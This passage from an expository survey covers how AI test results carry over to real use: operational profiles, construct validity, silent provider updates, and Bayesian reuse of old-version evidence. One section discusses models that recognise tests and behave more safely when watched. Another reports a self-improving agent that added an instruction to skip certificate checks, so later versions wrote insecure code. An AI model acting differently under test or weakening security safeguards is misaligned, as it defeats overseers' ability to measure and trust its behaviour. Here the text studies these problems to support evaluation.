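A toy problem with points on a square used 62,500 cells. The average failure rate over all cells was 0.30%. Weighting the cells by the estimated profile raised it to 0.49%, because inputs were more common near the border between classes, where the classifier made most of its mistakes.

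The classifier's error rate on an ordinary test set was 1.8%, well above either figure. Dong and colleagues take the difference as a sign that the classifier is robust. But if the test points came from the same operational profile, 1.8% is a direct estimate of the same quantity that the model estimates at 0.49%. The discrepancy may arise because Dong and colleagues accept the classifier's majority answer as correct in cells that contain no labelled data, so a cell in which the classifier is consistently wrong counts as nearly free of failures. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption if the classifier performs very poorly in some regions.

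Photographs have too many pixels for anyone to check every cell, so Dong and colleagues compress each image to as few as 8 numbers, estimate the profile from the compressed data and test a random sample of cells. On handwritten digits, the estimate weighted by the profile was far below the unweighted one. The two were closer on a set of small colour photographs.

The model also made it possible to see a trade-off that can't be seen from accuracy or robustness alone. Adversarial training, which trains a classifier to resist small changes to its inputs, lowered the estimated failure probability on the photographs even though it raised the ordinary test error from 8.5% to 16.3%. On a real ground robot recognising traffic signs, it cut average precision, a standard score for object detection, from 0.98 to about 0.81. Dong and colleagues concluded that such a large loss could make the robot less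 reliable overall.

They assumed rather than showed that their profiles matched real use, while noting that developers often collect balanced training data, with similar numbers of examples from every category, whatever the mix in operation. They also treated the estimates for different cells as independent, which they call hard to justify in practice. For images, they counted only the uncertainty from sampling cells and ignored any error in the estimated frequencies and failure rates. They list learning an accurate profile over images from sparse data as an open problem.

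### Rival extensions of the same record

Both methods begin with a decision about which demands belong together. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in the 1950s why past observations alone cannot settle such a decision. Suppose every emerald examined so far is green. An emerald is "grue" if it is green and first examined before some future date, or if it is blue and not examined before that date. Every emerald examined so far is therefore grue as well as green. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the record equally well, but they imply different colors for the first emerald examined after the date, and examining more emeralds before then will not show which is true.

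Goodman answered that people have successfully projected "green" onto new cases in the past but have not done so with "grue". Other philosophers put more weight on background theory and causes. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) draws the modest lesson from the puzzle that evaluators should state the rule they use to extend a result so that others can challenge it.

Reynolds gives the example of a model that does well on legal questions supplied with all the necessary sources. It may be good at legal reasoning, or only at questions that come with their sources, or only at patterns common in questions of that type. Each explanation fits the test results, but they imply different performance when a lawyer asks the model to find the current law. A thousand more questions of the same type would not show which explanation is correct, but a few that required a search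 might. Likewise, the hospital's classifier may be good at detecting bleeding in general, or only on scans from the makes of scanner in the vendor's collection.

Even conditions that look irrelevant can affect a model's performance. Reynolds describes an experiment by Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) that added irrelevant context to benchmark questions. Across 32 pairings of model and benchmark, the average score changed by a median of less than 1 percentage point, but in the median pairing the scores on individual questions moved by an average of nearly 7 points. Gains on some questions had cancelled losses on others, which might not happen for a user with a different mix of questions.

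### What a benchmark measures

Psychologists and other social scientists have long had to justify broad descriptions of test results. They call the abstract trait a test is meant to measure, such as intelligence, a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which the test measures that trait. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 articles on language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found weaknesses in construct validity and warned that a high score may be irrelevant or misleading if the benchmark lacks it.

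*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two classic checks, convergent and discriminant validity. For convergent validity, models' scores should correlate across benchmarks that measure the same ability, such as mathematical reasoning. For discriminant validity, the pattern of correlations should also separate these benchmarks from tests of other abilities.

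Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trace many of the problems to the way AI researchers tend to go straight from a loose idea to a set of questions, without first defining what observable behaviour would count as an instance of that idea. One mathematics benchmark starts from "problem-solving abilities" and another from AI's possible contributions to research, yet people treat both as measures of mathematical reasoning. Some scores also correlate with how often particular numbers appear in a model's training data, which should have nothing to do with reasoning.

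Wallach and colleagues argue that validating a test against labelled data, as many engineers would say they already do, establishes only one narrow kind of validity. This is most of what the hospital's classifier needs, since a scan either shows a bleed or does not. It provides much less of the support needed for a claim that a model has good clinical judgement, because experts may disagree about what that means.

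A test can pass some of these checks and still fail to predict behaviour. In a 2026 study that Reynolds cites, Jung and colleagues gave language models psychological questionnaires written for people. The scores correlated much as theory predicts; those for sexism and racism, for example, correlated at 0.47. But the models ranked differently by questionnaire score than by behaviour on matching practical tasks, and for both sexism and racism the two rankings ran in opposite directions.

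### Sound studies that do not form a chain

Claims about use often rest on several studies by different people. A developer shows that a model scores well, a second team shows that reviewers catch most errors, and a buyer concludes that the reviewed work will be good. Reynolds argues that two inferences can each be justified without justifying the longer inference that joins them. In his notation, where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the two inferences and $\text{Warr}$ means "is warranted",

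$$\text{Warr}(C_1) \wedge \text{Warr}(C_2) \not\Rightarrow \text{Warr}(C_2 \circ C_1).$$

Sometimes the studies measure different things. Suppose a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the sources, and lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from a product built on it. Both results may be true even if the product's search misses a decisive case on one request in five, leaving a fifth of the finished memos defective. Neither study would detect this, because the first did not involve searching and the second counted only invented citations.

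The chain can also break when the studies cover exactly the same systems and requests. Suppose two systems each draft 1,000 memos. The one with the higher benchmark score produces 50 defective drafts and the other produces 450. Reviewers catch 450 of the 500 defective drafts, or 90%. Applying that rate to both systems predicts that 5 defective memos will remain for the high scorer and 45 for the low scorer. But suppose the high scorer's defects are mostly missing cases, and reviewers catch only 10 of its 50 defective drafts, while the low scorer's are mostly invented citations, and reviewers catch 440 of its 450. The high scorer then leaves 40 defective memos and the low scorer 10. The benchmark correctly predicted which system would write better drafts, and the average catch rate was correct, but combining them favors the system that leaves more defective memos after review. These numbers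 are invented, but Reynolds describes the pattern.

Legal publishers made an inference of this kind when they advertised research tools as free of hallucinations (invented or unsupported statements) because the tools retrieve text from trusted legal databases before answering. One publisher promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh and colleagues (2025), whose work Reynolds uses as his main real case, found no empirical evidence published with these claims. When they tested the tools, those from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters each hallucinated on more than 17% of queries, and the Thomson Reuters tool gave incomplete answers on more than 60%. The vendors had good grounds for their claims about where the text came from, but those grounds did not show how the tools would use it.

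A specialist in educational testing could object that none of this is new. Michael Kane's theory of validity already requires test users to state and support every inference between a score and a decision, and Kane warns that strong evidence for one part of the argument cannot make up for weakness in another. Reynolds concedes that his principle fills no gap in the theory, but defends it on practical grounds. He argues that Kane assumes the inferences form a chain, and that in AI often nobody has checked that they do, because a developer sees the benchmark, a customer sees the finished work, and neither sees everything in between.

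Reynolds therefore asks evaluators to record five things for both the evidence and the conclusion of each inference: the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. Comparing the records would expose the mismatch in the first legal example, but would expose the one in the second only if someone had thought to record the type of defect. The procedure is also untried, and he proposes a study of whether evaluators who use it catch more errors.

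Users can often avoid a long chain by testing the finished work directly. Reynolds imagines a law firm that samples 200 of its own requests about termination clauses, has lawyers review the drafted memos as they normally would, and finds one defective. The 95% upper bound on the defect rate is 2.35%, which meets the firm's limit of 3%. When the firm adds irrelevant cases to the search results, two memos are defective and the bound rises to 3.11%, so the test doesn't settle whether the product meets the limit under those conditions. On requests about notice periods, 18 of 200 memos are defective, so the firm should not rely on the product for them. These results would justify one use and rule out another, but they would not show whether the underlying model is good at legal reasoning.

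A hospital could run the same kind of study with its own scans and doctors. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), guidance from Singapore's AI safety institute, likewise advises evaluators to access a system the way its users do, with the same tools, filters and memory. To test a system for medical documentation, it recommends having the system summarise consultations rather than answer multiple-choice questions. Such tests used to be rare. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that, by December 2023, fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations took account of how people interact with it.

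### Systems that recognise a test

Evaluators can copy the conditions of use closely and still leave some sign that a demand is part of a test. Such signs hardly matter for a classifier of head scans, but they do matter for language models that can reason about their own situation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's September report on that model's safety testing, has sections on "metagaming" in evaluations and in training. Metagaming is, roughly, reasoning about the test instead of the task.

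A model that can recognise tests comes close to a real case of Goodman's puzzle. "The model acts safely" and "the model acts safely when it recognises a test" fit the same test record but predict different behaviour in use. If the model recognises every test, further tests will not separate the two hypotheses. Reweighting the test data will not help either, because the data contain no demands that the model takes for real use.

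A model that recognises tests does not necessarily act differently in use. If it does, the effect on a measured failure rate can be large. Suppose a model takes a harmful action on 1 in 1,000 demands that it takes for real use and on 1 in 10,000 that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of tests, evaluators will measure

$$0.8 \times 0.0001 + 0.2 \times 0.001 = 0.00028,$$

or less than a third of the rate in use. If a later model recognises 95% of tests and is otherwise identical, the measured rate falls to 0.000145. The later model would look about twice as safe, although its users would see no improvement.

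Developers can respond by making tests harder to tell from real work, for instance by building them from records of it. The GPT-6 Astra card includes a section on forecasting misaligned behaviour by simulating deployment, based on traffic from OpenAI's internal use of its coding agent Codex. But in a conversation, as Wallach and colleagues point out, what users type depends on what the system has already told them. Once a new model answers differently from the old one, the next recorded message responds to something the new model never wrote. Evaluators can simulate the user instead, but they have to show that the simulated user behaves like a real one.

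## When the tested system is no longer the system in use

After the vendor retrained the hospital's classifier in March, the system in use was no longer the one that had been tested. Retraining is the most obvious way this can happen, but a hospital that watched only for retraining would miss most of the others.

### Kinds of change

A test result can go out of date when a system's surroundings change, even if the system itself is locked. The hospital might buy new scanners, or a new guideline might change which faint marks radiologists count as a bleed. The classifier's weights are unchanged, so it is still the version that passed the test and premise 4 holds. But the new scanners break premise 3, because the hospital's scans no longer resemble the test scans, and the new guideline breaks premise 1, because January's labels follow a rule that the hospital has dropped.

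Providers also change the systems themselves, and not only the weights. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts changes to online AI services by layer. At the model layer, a provider may train the weights further or store them at lower numerical precision to save computing power. At the system layer, it may edit the standing instructions the model receives before each request, the safety filters, the documents the model can retrieve, or the rule that decides which model or how much computation a request gets. Differences can also arise at the surface, for instance between a company's chatbot and the interface that other companies' software uses to call the model. Current rules mostly concern the model layer. A hospital that asked its vendor only about the weights, for example, would not hear about a new filter that rejects blurred scans.

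Some systems change because they learn in use. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a framework for judging deployed language-model systems, separates slow changes to a model's weights from fast changes to a store of facts, preferences and notes outside the model. The store is easier to correct than the weights, since deleting an item requires no retraining. But an assistant that keeps separate notes on each of a million users runs as a million slightly different versions, and testers will have seen almost none of them.

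### An interview study

For *AI Impermanence*, Brecker, Lins and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 experts who build, assess or study AI systems about how such changes affect their work. Fourteen had technical jobs in industry, four were assessors and eight were researchers. The 25 interviews took place between August and November 2022. The researchers sorted the origins of change much as above. Some changes happen by accident, as when the world shifts or the data contain a hidden flaw, some come from updates such as retraining, and some occur by design in systems that keep learning. They then derived eight consequences for assessment. The last column of the table relates each one to the four premises of the hospital's inference.

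| Consequence | Example or reason from the interviews | Premise at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors struggle to tell wanted changes from unwanted ones | Retraining on new data can introduce a bias that nobody notices | 4 |
| They cannot test for outside changes that have not happened yet | No data exist on customers' future preferences | 3 |
| They cannot see what a complex model has learned | A model may have come to rely on the lighting in its images | 4 |
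| They miss rare cases | A system that detected illnesses from people's steps failed on someone with a rare illness | 2 |
| Human bias can return after developers remove it | A face recognition system that keeps learning may see mostly white people and get better at recognising them | 4 |
| A certificate may not carry over to another region or organisation | Companies extended models to new settings, where they often failed, and had to withdraw them | 3 |
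| A certificate can lose its validity although the system stays the same | A model that predicted bread roll sales perfectly three years ago is probably wrong today | 3 |
| Systems that learn continuously need continuous reassessment | Each round of learning may require a check of the whole system | 4 |

Four of the eight can affect a system that never changes. One of these, the rare illness, is hardly a change, since it already existed during testing and the developers had not encountered it. The other three support one of the study's main arguments, that locking a system does not keep its assessment valid. Interviewees said that organisations often avoid retraining because they fear unwanted changes. These organisations keep the version that passed the test while its operating conditions drift away from those of the test. One machine learning engineer could not think of "a single use case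 where the data basis would never change". Certificates under the EU's data protection law can last three years if the system does not change substantially, but Brecker and colleagues argue that no fixed period suits AI systems in general.

Interviews can show which problems practitioners meet and how they reason about them, but not how often deployed systems change or how much dependability they lose when they do. This sample was small and mostly European, with only four assessors. The interviews ended in the month that OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the interviewees had little experience of language models that a provider updates for millions of customers at once. Brecker and colleagues recommend remedies, such as setting a separate validity period for each system, but they did not test any.

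### Instacart and Zillow

Brecker and colleagues open with two business failures as examples of impermanence. Sources closer to the events tell both stories somewhat differently.

Instacart, a US grocery delivery company, used a model to predict whether a product would be on the shelf at a particular store. According to Vanian (2020), in *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic*, the company's metric for judging the model fell from 93% to 61% starting in mid-March 2020, as shoppers emptied stores of toilet paper, eggs and cleaning products. Reweighting the old test results could have corrected for the new mix of products ordered, but not for the fact that predictions for many of those products had become less reliable.

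The engineers had been training the model on several weeks of data and cut this to ten days at most, accepting less data so that it would be more recent. They also updated its predictions every hour instead of every three hours and adjusted its settings. By June the metric had recovered to about 85%. Instacart later explained on its blog that its models need many observations before they adapt to a sudden shift. It therefore added thresholds for how likely a product must be to be in stock before customers can order it. Staff can change these thresholds by retailer, location or product type without retraining anything. One sudden shift thus led to a series of new versions of the system, some with the same weights.

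Brecker and colleagues suggest that Instacart noticed the fall too late. Vanian reports that the falling metric alerted the engineers, but not how long this took. Instacart had a quick source of correct answers because its shoppers marked each item as found or not found, whereas a hospital may learn of a missed bleed much later, if at all.

The other case is Zillow, a US property website that bought homes at prices based on an algorithm's estimates and resold them. In November 2021 Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close this business. It wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million, because it had paid more for them that quarter than it now expected to resell them for. Brecker and colleagues, citing secondary accounts, attribute the loss to model drift, meaning that nobody had adjusted the algorithm to a changing market. Zillow's chief executive did blame the unpredictability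 of house prices, but the company also made deliberate changes that year. The Real Deal's *Hubris vs machines vs humans* (2021) quotes its finance chief telling analysts that it had decided to buy homes faster. Full Stack Economics' *How Zillow's homebuying scheme lost $881 million* reports that Zillow's offers were too low to compete while prices were rising quickly early in the year, and that the company then changed how its algorithm bid. That change would count as an update, so it would raise the same premise 4 problem as any other update.

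*Zillow Offers' "Volatile Error Rate"*, a business school case by Lichtendahl and Boatright (2022), discusses another possible cause, adverse selection. If an algorithm overvalues half of all homes by 5% and undervalues the rest by 5%, its average error is zero. But if only the owners of overvalued homes accept its offers, the company overpays by 5% on every home it buys. An accuracy test on all homes would miss this problem, which can exist from the first day, without any drift or update. In a working paper, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues found that this kind of home buying is profitable only for the houses that are easiest to value and sell.

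These accounts do not establish how much each cause contributed, so Zillow is a poor example of pure drift. A company trying to avoid the same loss would need a different safeguard for each cause. Fresher data would help against a moving market, and testing the new version would help against a bad bidding rule, but only measuring errors on the homes actually bought would reveal adverse selection.

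### What counts as the same system

A product name may not identify which version of a model was tested. The Chinese company DeepSeek has offered a model under the name deepseek-chat since May 2024. Abraham and Bucknall traced ten documented releases behind that name over nineteen months, so two hospitals that tested "deepseek-chat" a year apart could report contradictory results that are both correct. Google and Anthropic also document that some of their general model names point to newer versions over time. Seven providers in the study run both a chatbot and a programming interface, and none of them discloses which dated version the chatbot is using.

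The same weights can also be used in several different systems. Microsoft's Azure service applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own interface does not. Together AI discloses the numerical precision at which it runs OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, but its competitor Groq, also a hosting company, does not. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own interface in April 2026, but Amazon's cloud service scheduled it to remain available for another 143 days.

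A stricter way to check that two systems are the same is to compare their files. Replicate, another hosting company, labels every deployment with a content hash, a code calculated from the files that changes if the files change. An evaluator who records the hash can later request the same version, though customers still have to trust Replicate to run the files the hash refers to.

This test is too strict for some purposes. Correcting a spelling mistake in a prompt makes a new version, but few people would discard a year of evidence because of it. The test is too lax for other purposes, since identical model files can come with different stored notes or retrieved documents. An assessor needs to know whether the new system fails about as often as the old one on the same demands, and comparing files can only provide evidence of this. The answer can also depend on the claim. New weights may not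 affect a claim about availability but may undermine one about missed bleeds. However, guessing which changes are harmless is risky, as the experiment that added irrelevant context to benchmark questions showed.

### How much outsiders can check

Customers can compare two versions of a system only if they know it has changed. Abraham and Bucknall call an update silent if it materially affects what users experience and the provider does not publicly disclose it. Their Silent Updates Scorecard measures how well providers disclose changes after release. It has 29 questions on topics such as version names, change logs, retirement policies and safety reports, and a maximum score of 37 points. The nine providers averaged 16.4 points (44.4%), with scores ranging from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI.

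| Practice | Providers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Offers dated or otherwise versioned model names | 9 |
| Publishes quantitative safety results | 7 |
| Documents a name that customers can use to stay on one version | 5 |
| Publishes a list of which version each general name now points to | 2 |
| Names the exact version evaluated in its safety report | 1, in part |
| Lets outsiders match the system being served to the one evaluated | 0 |

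Most providers publish safety tests, but the results are hard to connect to what customers receive. OpenAI's forty-page report on GPT-5, for example, gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Developers use dated versions such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and OpenAI did not specify which of these it had tested. Anthropic came closest to making the connection. It names a fixed version and states that it evaluated the final release, but some of its results on dangerous capabilities are the highest scores among several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Those scores are useful as cautious upper estimates, but they do not describe the system on sale. Even when a provider names the exact version, the customer has only the provider's word that the same weights, instructions and filters are behind the interface.

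Abraham and Bucknall also scored seven hosting companies, which run models made by others, on four separate criteria. Six companies met three of them, and Fireworks AI met two. Only Together AI disclosed numerical precision model by model, which shows that a host can do so.

One person did all the scoring. The co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the providers independently, so nobody knows how closely two raters would agree. The paper also gives two different counts, four and three, for the providers that document changes in behaviour version by version. More importantly, the scorecard measures disclosure, not change, so a provider with a low score may update its systems far less often than one with a high score. The zero in the last row also reflects a strict criterion, which requires that outsiders be able to make the match from public information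 alone. A provider that let a regulator or a large customer inspect its records in private would get no credit.

Customers could test the service repeatedly and look for differences, but their contract may prohibit this. Six of the nine providers in the sample have terms that either forbid benchmarking or restrict competing uses in ways that could cover it. Cohere is the only one with an explicit ban, although it discloses more than almost any of the others.

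### Measuring the difference between two versions

If an evaluator can run both versions, a simple statistic shows how much they differ. Abbas and colleagues define it as the share of requests on which the two versions produce different outcomes:

$$D = \Pr\left[g_{\text{old}}(x) \neq g_{\text{new}}(x)\right],$$

where $x$ is a request drawn from actual use and $g(x)$ is what the system does with it, such as answer, decline, pass it to a person or authorise an action. In practice, the evaluator estimates $D$ by running both versions on a fixed set of requests.

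For the hospital's classifier, the outcome is "bleed" or "no bleed". Suppose the January and March models each mislabel 20 of the same 1,000 scans, so both are 98% accurate. If they mislabel the same 20, $D$ is zero. If they have no errors in common, the March model has fixed 20 errors and made 20 new ones, and $D$ is 4%. In the second case, doctors who had learned which scans the January model tended to get wrong would now be double-checking the wrong ones, even though accuracy hasn't changed.

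The statistic $D$ counts a fixed error the same as a new one, and a missed bleed the same as a false alarm. Abbas and colleagues point out that it also cannot detect a change in the content of an answer if the type of outcome stays the same. For example, if the old version recommends 5 milligrams of a drug and the new one recommends 50, $D$ does not change, because both versions gave an answer. They therefore advise checking correctness separately and inspecting the requests that produce a nonzero value.

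Language models can respond differently to the same request on different runs. If a system passes a request to a person 10% of the time and answers it otherwise, two runs of the same version will differ on that request with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%. An evaluator has to measure this background rate before attributing any difference to an update. Small changes can also add up across releases. If each of ten releases changes the outcome on 1% of requests, the last may differ from the tested version on up to 10%, even though no comparison between consecutive releases showed a worrying change.

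Two models that predict a number can be equally accurate and still disagree systematically. In *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, Žliobaitė (2026) trained two simple models to infer air temperature from chemical and humidity sensors. They had similar errors on later data, similarly reliable margins of error and similar tolerance of noise in the inputs, so they would have seemed interchangeable in an ordinary evaluation. But the gap between their readings varied systematically with the true temperature. Žliobaitė chose partly different sensors for the two models for the demonstration, so it did not compare one model before and after retraining. Her argument still applies to retraining, because many different models can achieve a low average error, and new data may lead to a different one.

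This matters most when people compare readings over time. Suppose a hospital uses a model to estimate the volume of a patient's bleed, and the vendor updates the model between Monday's scan and Friday's. A stable bleed could appear to grow, even if both versions have the same average error. Žliobaitė recommends training several models in the same way and checking whether they agree. A vendor could do this before release, but a hospital usually could not.

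In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou documented shifts in ChatGPT's behaviour between versions, and by 2024 Qi and colleagues had found that even harmless fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) can weaken a model's safety behaviour. In *Beyond Update Counts*, Zhao, Yin and colleagues (2026) made small edits to the weights of GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, to insert new facts, and measured how much its unrelated behaviour deteriorated. On one set of facts, two editing methods caused damage of about 2 and 5 percentage points. On another, involving four edits, the damage was between 41 and 43 points. Both methods had taught the model the new facts, so a test of those facts alone would have missed the damage. Current models are much larger and may react differently, but the experiment is a good reason to retest behaviour that an update was not meant to change.

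### Systems that update during the test

A system that learns in use can become a new version between one test question and the next. Let $x_i$ be the failure probability of the version that meets demand $i$. If the outcomes are independent and the updates follow a fixed plan, the chance of a clean record over $n$ demands is

$$(1-x_1)(1-x_2)\cdots(1-x_n) \le e^{-(x_1+x_2+\dots+x_n)}.$$

Requiring this chance to be at least 5% limits the sum of the $x_i$ to about 3, and so their average to about $3/n$. This is the same bound as for a locked system, but it applies to the average of all the versions tested. It does not limit $x_{n+1}$, the failure probability of the version that goes into service after the last update.

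Evaluators often summarise such systems by their number of updates and their score immediately afterwards. This can miss large differences in accuracy between update schedules. Zhao, Yin and colleagues took a language model with a memory inside its layers and divided the layers into four groups, each of which updated at a different rate. They tested all 24 ways of assigning the rates to the groups, all of which had the same total number of updates. On 6,000 tasks that required finding one planted fact in a text, accuracy ranged from 19.7% to 34.2% depending on the schedule.

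The schedules did not always matter, because on short questions the model often had to answer before the differences between them took effect. In one benchmark of 1,954 questions, swapping the two slowest rates changed the updates made before the answer on only one question. The swap therefore could not change accuracy by more than about 0.05 percentage points, and the measured change was zero. Two systems with different update schedules may thus behave the same on a particular test but differently for a user who submits longer documents.

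The meaning of a good score also depends on when the system is tested. In six settings that used a common lightweight method of updating weights, the model had learned the new information every time when tested immediately after the update. It did not meet the standard for remembering the information later, or the standard for leaving unrelated answers unchanged, in any of the six. Zhao and colleagues therefore want evaluators to record which updates came before each answer, and to report immediate learning, later recall and side effects separately. Testing a frozen copy of the system would avoid the problem, but the results would describe only that copy, and evaluators could not use them to predict what the system will learn next.

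A system may also revise its own improvement procedure. In their survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno in which one AI agent could rewrite both a second agent and its own method of rewriting. Some of the practice tasks meant to guide the improvement involved websites with self-signed security certificates, which a program normally rejects because no trusted authority vouches for them. In response, the first agent added a standing instruction to skip the certificate check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tasks. Pu and colleagues conclude that when the improvement procedure changes, the tests and safeguards that govern later updates need reassessment too.

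## Carrying evidence over from an old version to a new one

After the March retraining, the hospital has evidence about a classifier it no longer uses. The strictest response is to discard that evidence and start again. IEC 61508 comes close to requiring this, since it accepts a record of past use only for an identical system under identical conditions. The rule is statistically sound because the formulas for failure-free runs assume one fixed failure probability, and nobody knows whether a change to the system has altered it.

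The rule keeps evidence from building up for systems that change often. The safety monitor in the earlier example needed about 8,300 failure-free demands to raise an assessor's confidence from 90% to 95%. Suppose the monitor handles 1,000 demands a month and its maker updates it every three months. Confidence rises from 90% to 92% over each quarter, then returns to 90% with the next update. After ten years the monitor has handled 120,000 demands without a failure, and the assessor is no more confident in the newest release than in the first.

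The problem is especially severe for self-driving cars. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) explain in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* that the required accident rates are tiny, machine learning undermines the usual ways of verifying a design, makers change the cars frequently, and realistic tests on public roads may need complicated permission. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, suggest that the rule is too "Draconian". A small change can ruin a system's reliability, but this is rare, so the old record is still relevant, though somewhat less so, and it is difficult to work out how much less.

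Other regulators let a new product benefit from an old one's record. The US Food and Drug Administration has a simplified route to market for medical devices that are "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, and French railway law requires a changed system to be at least as safe overall as the one before. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) found that nobody seemed to have stated such notions formally or studied what they imply for an assessment. They also mention that this reasoning failed when engineers reused the Ariane 4 rocket's inertial platform in Ariane 5, mistakenly believing that conditions on the new rocket would be no harder for it. In her doctoral thesis, *A Contribution to Probabilistic Dependability Assessment*, Aghazadeh Chakherlou (2024) notes that standards that do allow old evidence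 fail to specify how much weight it should get, which makes overly optimistic claims more likely.

### Two linked unknowns

Littlewood and colleagues treat the old version, A, and the new version, B, as having two different failure probabilities, $x_A$ and $x_B$, both unknown. The assessor's prior then covers pairs of values. One pair might be "A fails on 1 in 1,000 demands and B on 1 in 5,000", and the prior gives a probability to each such pair. If A has handled $m$ demands without a failure and B has handled $n$, Bayes' theorem multiplies the probability of each pair by

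$$(1-x_A)^m(1-x_B)^n$$

and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A's record can therefore change the assessor's view of B, but only if the prior links the two values. Without a link, learning that A is excellent would reveal nothing about B.

The link that Littlewood and colleagues chose is the belief that B is probably no worse than A:

$$\Pr(x_B \le x_A) = \varphi.$$

As in the single-system method, an imaginary opponent then picks the least favourable prior consistent with what the assessor has stated.

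Littlewood and colleagues show that using everything known about A's failure probability as the prior for B is too optimistic, even when the assessor is certain that B is no worse than A. In one of their examples, A's failure probability averages about 1 in 1,000, and B then handles 100,000 demands without a failure. Using A's prior gives B an expected failure probability of about 9 in a million, but the worst case consistent with B being no worse than A is about 26 in a million.

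The shortcut goes wrong because it lets B be terrible whenever A might be terrible. A terrible B would fail early in testing, so B's successes quickly rule that possibility out. But if A is terrible, a B that is no worse than A could also be mediocre and survive a long test, so the opponent makes B mediocre instead.

A belief in improvement can also leave B's worst-case expected failure probability with a lower limit that no amount of testing removes. Suppose an assessor is 99% confident that A fails on at most 1 in 1,000 demands and 90% confident that B is no worse. After B handles 1,000 demands without a failure, the worst case is 0.00104. After 10,000, it reaches its limit of 0.001. The limit exists because these beliefs allow A to fail on exactly 1 in 1,000 demands and B to be exactly as bad as A. The assessor can get below it by justifying some belief that A is much better than 1 in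 1,000. With a 50% probability that A has no faults, the worst case after 10,000 successes falls to about 0.00004.

### How a good record can lower confidence

Salako and colleagues applied the same link to the usual question for assessors, how confident they can be that B meets a required bound. They found, oddly, that a long enough run of successes by A lowers confidence in B.

The safety monitor shows how this happens. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that each version fails on at most 1 in 100,000 demands, and 95% confident that B is no worse than A. The assessor wants to know whether B fails on at most 1 in 10,000. With these numbers, the worst-case prior that Salako and colleagues derived contains only four pairs.

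| Probability | A's failure probability | B's failure probability | Does B meet the bound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Yes |
| 5% | 1 (it always fails) | 1 in 100,000 | Yes |
| 5% | Just over 1 in 10,000 | Just over 1 in 10,000 | No |
| 5% | 0 (it never fails) | Just over 1 in 10,000 | No |

The pairs are consistent with all three beliefs. A meets its target with probability 85% + 5% = 90%, so does B, and B is worse than A only in the bottom row. Updating the pairs' probabilities on A's successes gives the following results.

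| A's demands without failure | Confidence that B meets the bound, before B has run | Successes B then needs for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 8,300 |
| 1 | 89.5% | 8,900 |
| 10,000 | 91.8% | 5,800 |
| 22,000 | 92.5% | 4,800 |
| 100,000 | 86.2% | 12,300 |
| 500,000 | 10.3% | 56,800 |

A's first success lowers confidence slightly, because it proves that A does not always fail and so eliminates a pair in which B was good. Further successes raise confidence for a while, because they make it unlikely that A fails on more than 1 in 10,000 demands and so effectively eliminate a pair in which B was bad. But a version that fails on only 1 in 100,000 demands is still unlikely to succeed 500,000 times in a row, while a version that never fails is certain to. After that many successes, the perfect A in the bottom row is by far the best explanation of the record, and confidence falls again because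 the opponent has paired this A with a B that just misses the bound.

Salako and colleagues use the example of a car with a required bound of one fatal event in 100 million miles. The old version's record helps most at about 460 million miles without a death. Beyond that, the more miles the old version drives safely, the further the new version has to drive to support the same claim.

Salako and colleagues expect readers to object to a worst-case prior in which a superb old version is a sign of an inadequate new one, because nobody believes this. They reply that nothing the assessor stated rules it out. An absurd worst-case prior may mean that the assessor left out something the evidence supports, or translated it wrongly into mathematics. It may also be an extreme case of priors that are individually plausible, and then the assessor cannot reject it merely because the conclusion is unwelcome.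 Salako and colleagues call it unethical and dangerous to try several versions of the belief and keep whichever gives the highest confidence.

For some changes, the evidence supports only the weak belief. Suppose B is a new product built to the same specification as A, but by better methods. The assessor may know from past projects that a product built by the better methods is no worse than one built by the old methods 95% of the time. This figure describes the two kinds of product in general, so it does not imply that B is probably no worse than this particular A. If A's long record suggests that it is an unusually good example of its kind, B may well be worse.

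*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies the weak belief to a change of surroundings instead of a change of software. Its example is a self-driving car that has operated in a city in winter and is about to operate there in summer. Adverse conditions make up 14% of winter scenarios and 9% of summer ones, so the paper sets the belief that summer is no worse at 90%. It also assumes 80% confidence that the car fails on at most 1 in 10,000 scenarios in each season. The paper reports that, after 200 failure-free summer scenarios, counting 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises confidence that the car fails on at most 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios from 84.4% to 89.9%. It estimates that those 1,000 winter scenarios are equivalent to about 120 summer ones, and that the benefit levels off as the winter record grows.

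The four-pair prior also fits the beliefs in this example and gives lower figures, 82.7% and 84.7%, so the published percentages seem too high to be true worst cases. By the same calculation, the winter record is worth about 160 summer scenarios, which still supports the finding that old evidence counts, but for much less than new evidence. However, confidence would peak at about 2,200 winter scenarios and then decline, which the published example doesn't show because it stops at 1,000.

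### Unconditional improvement

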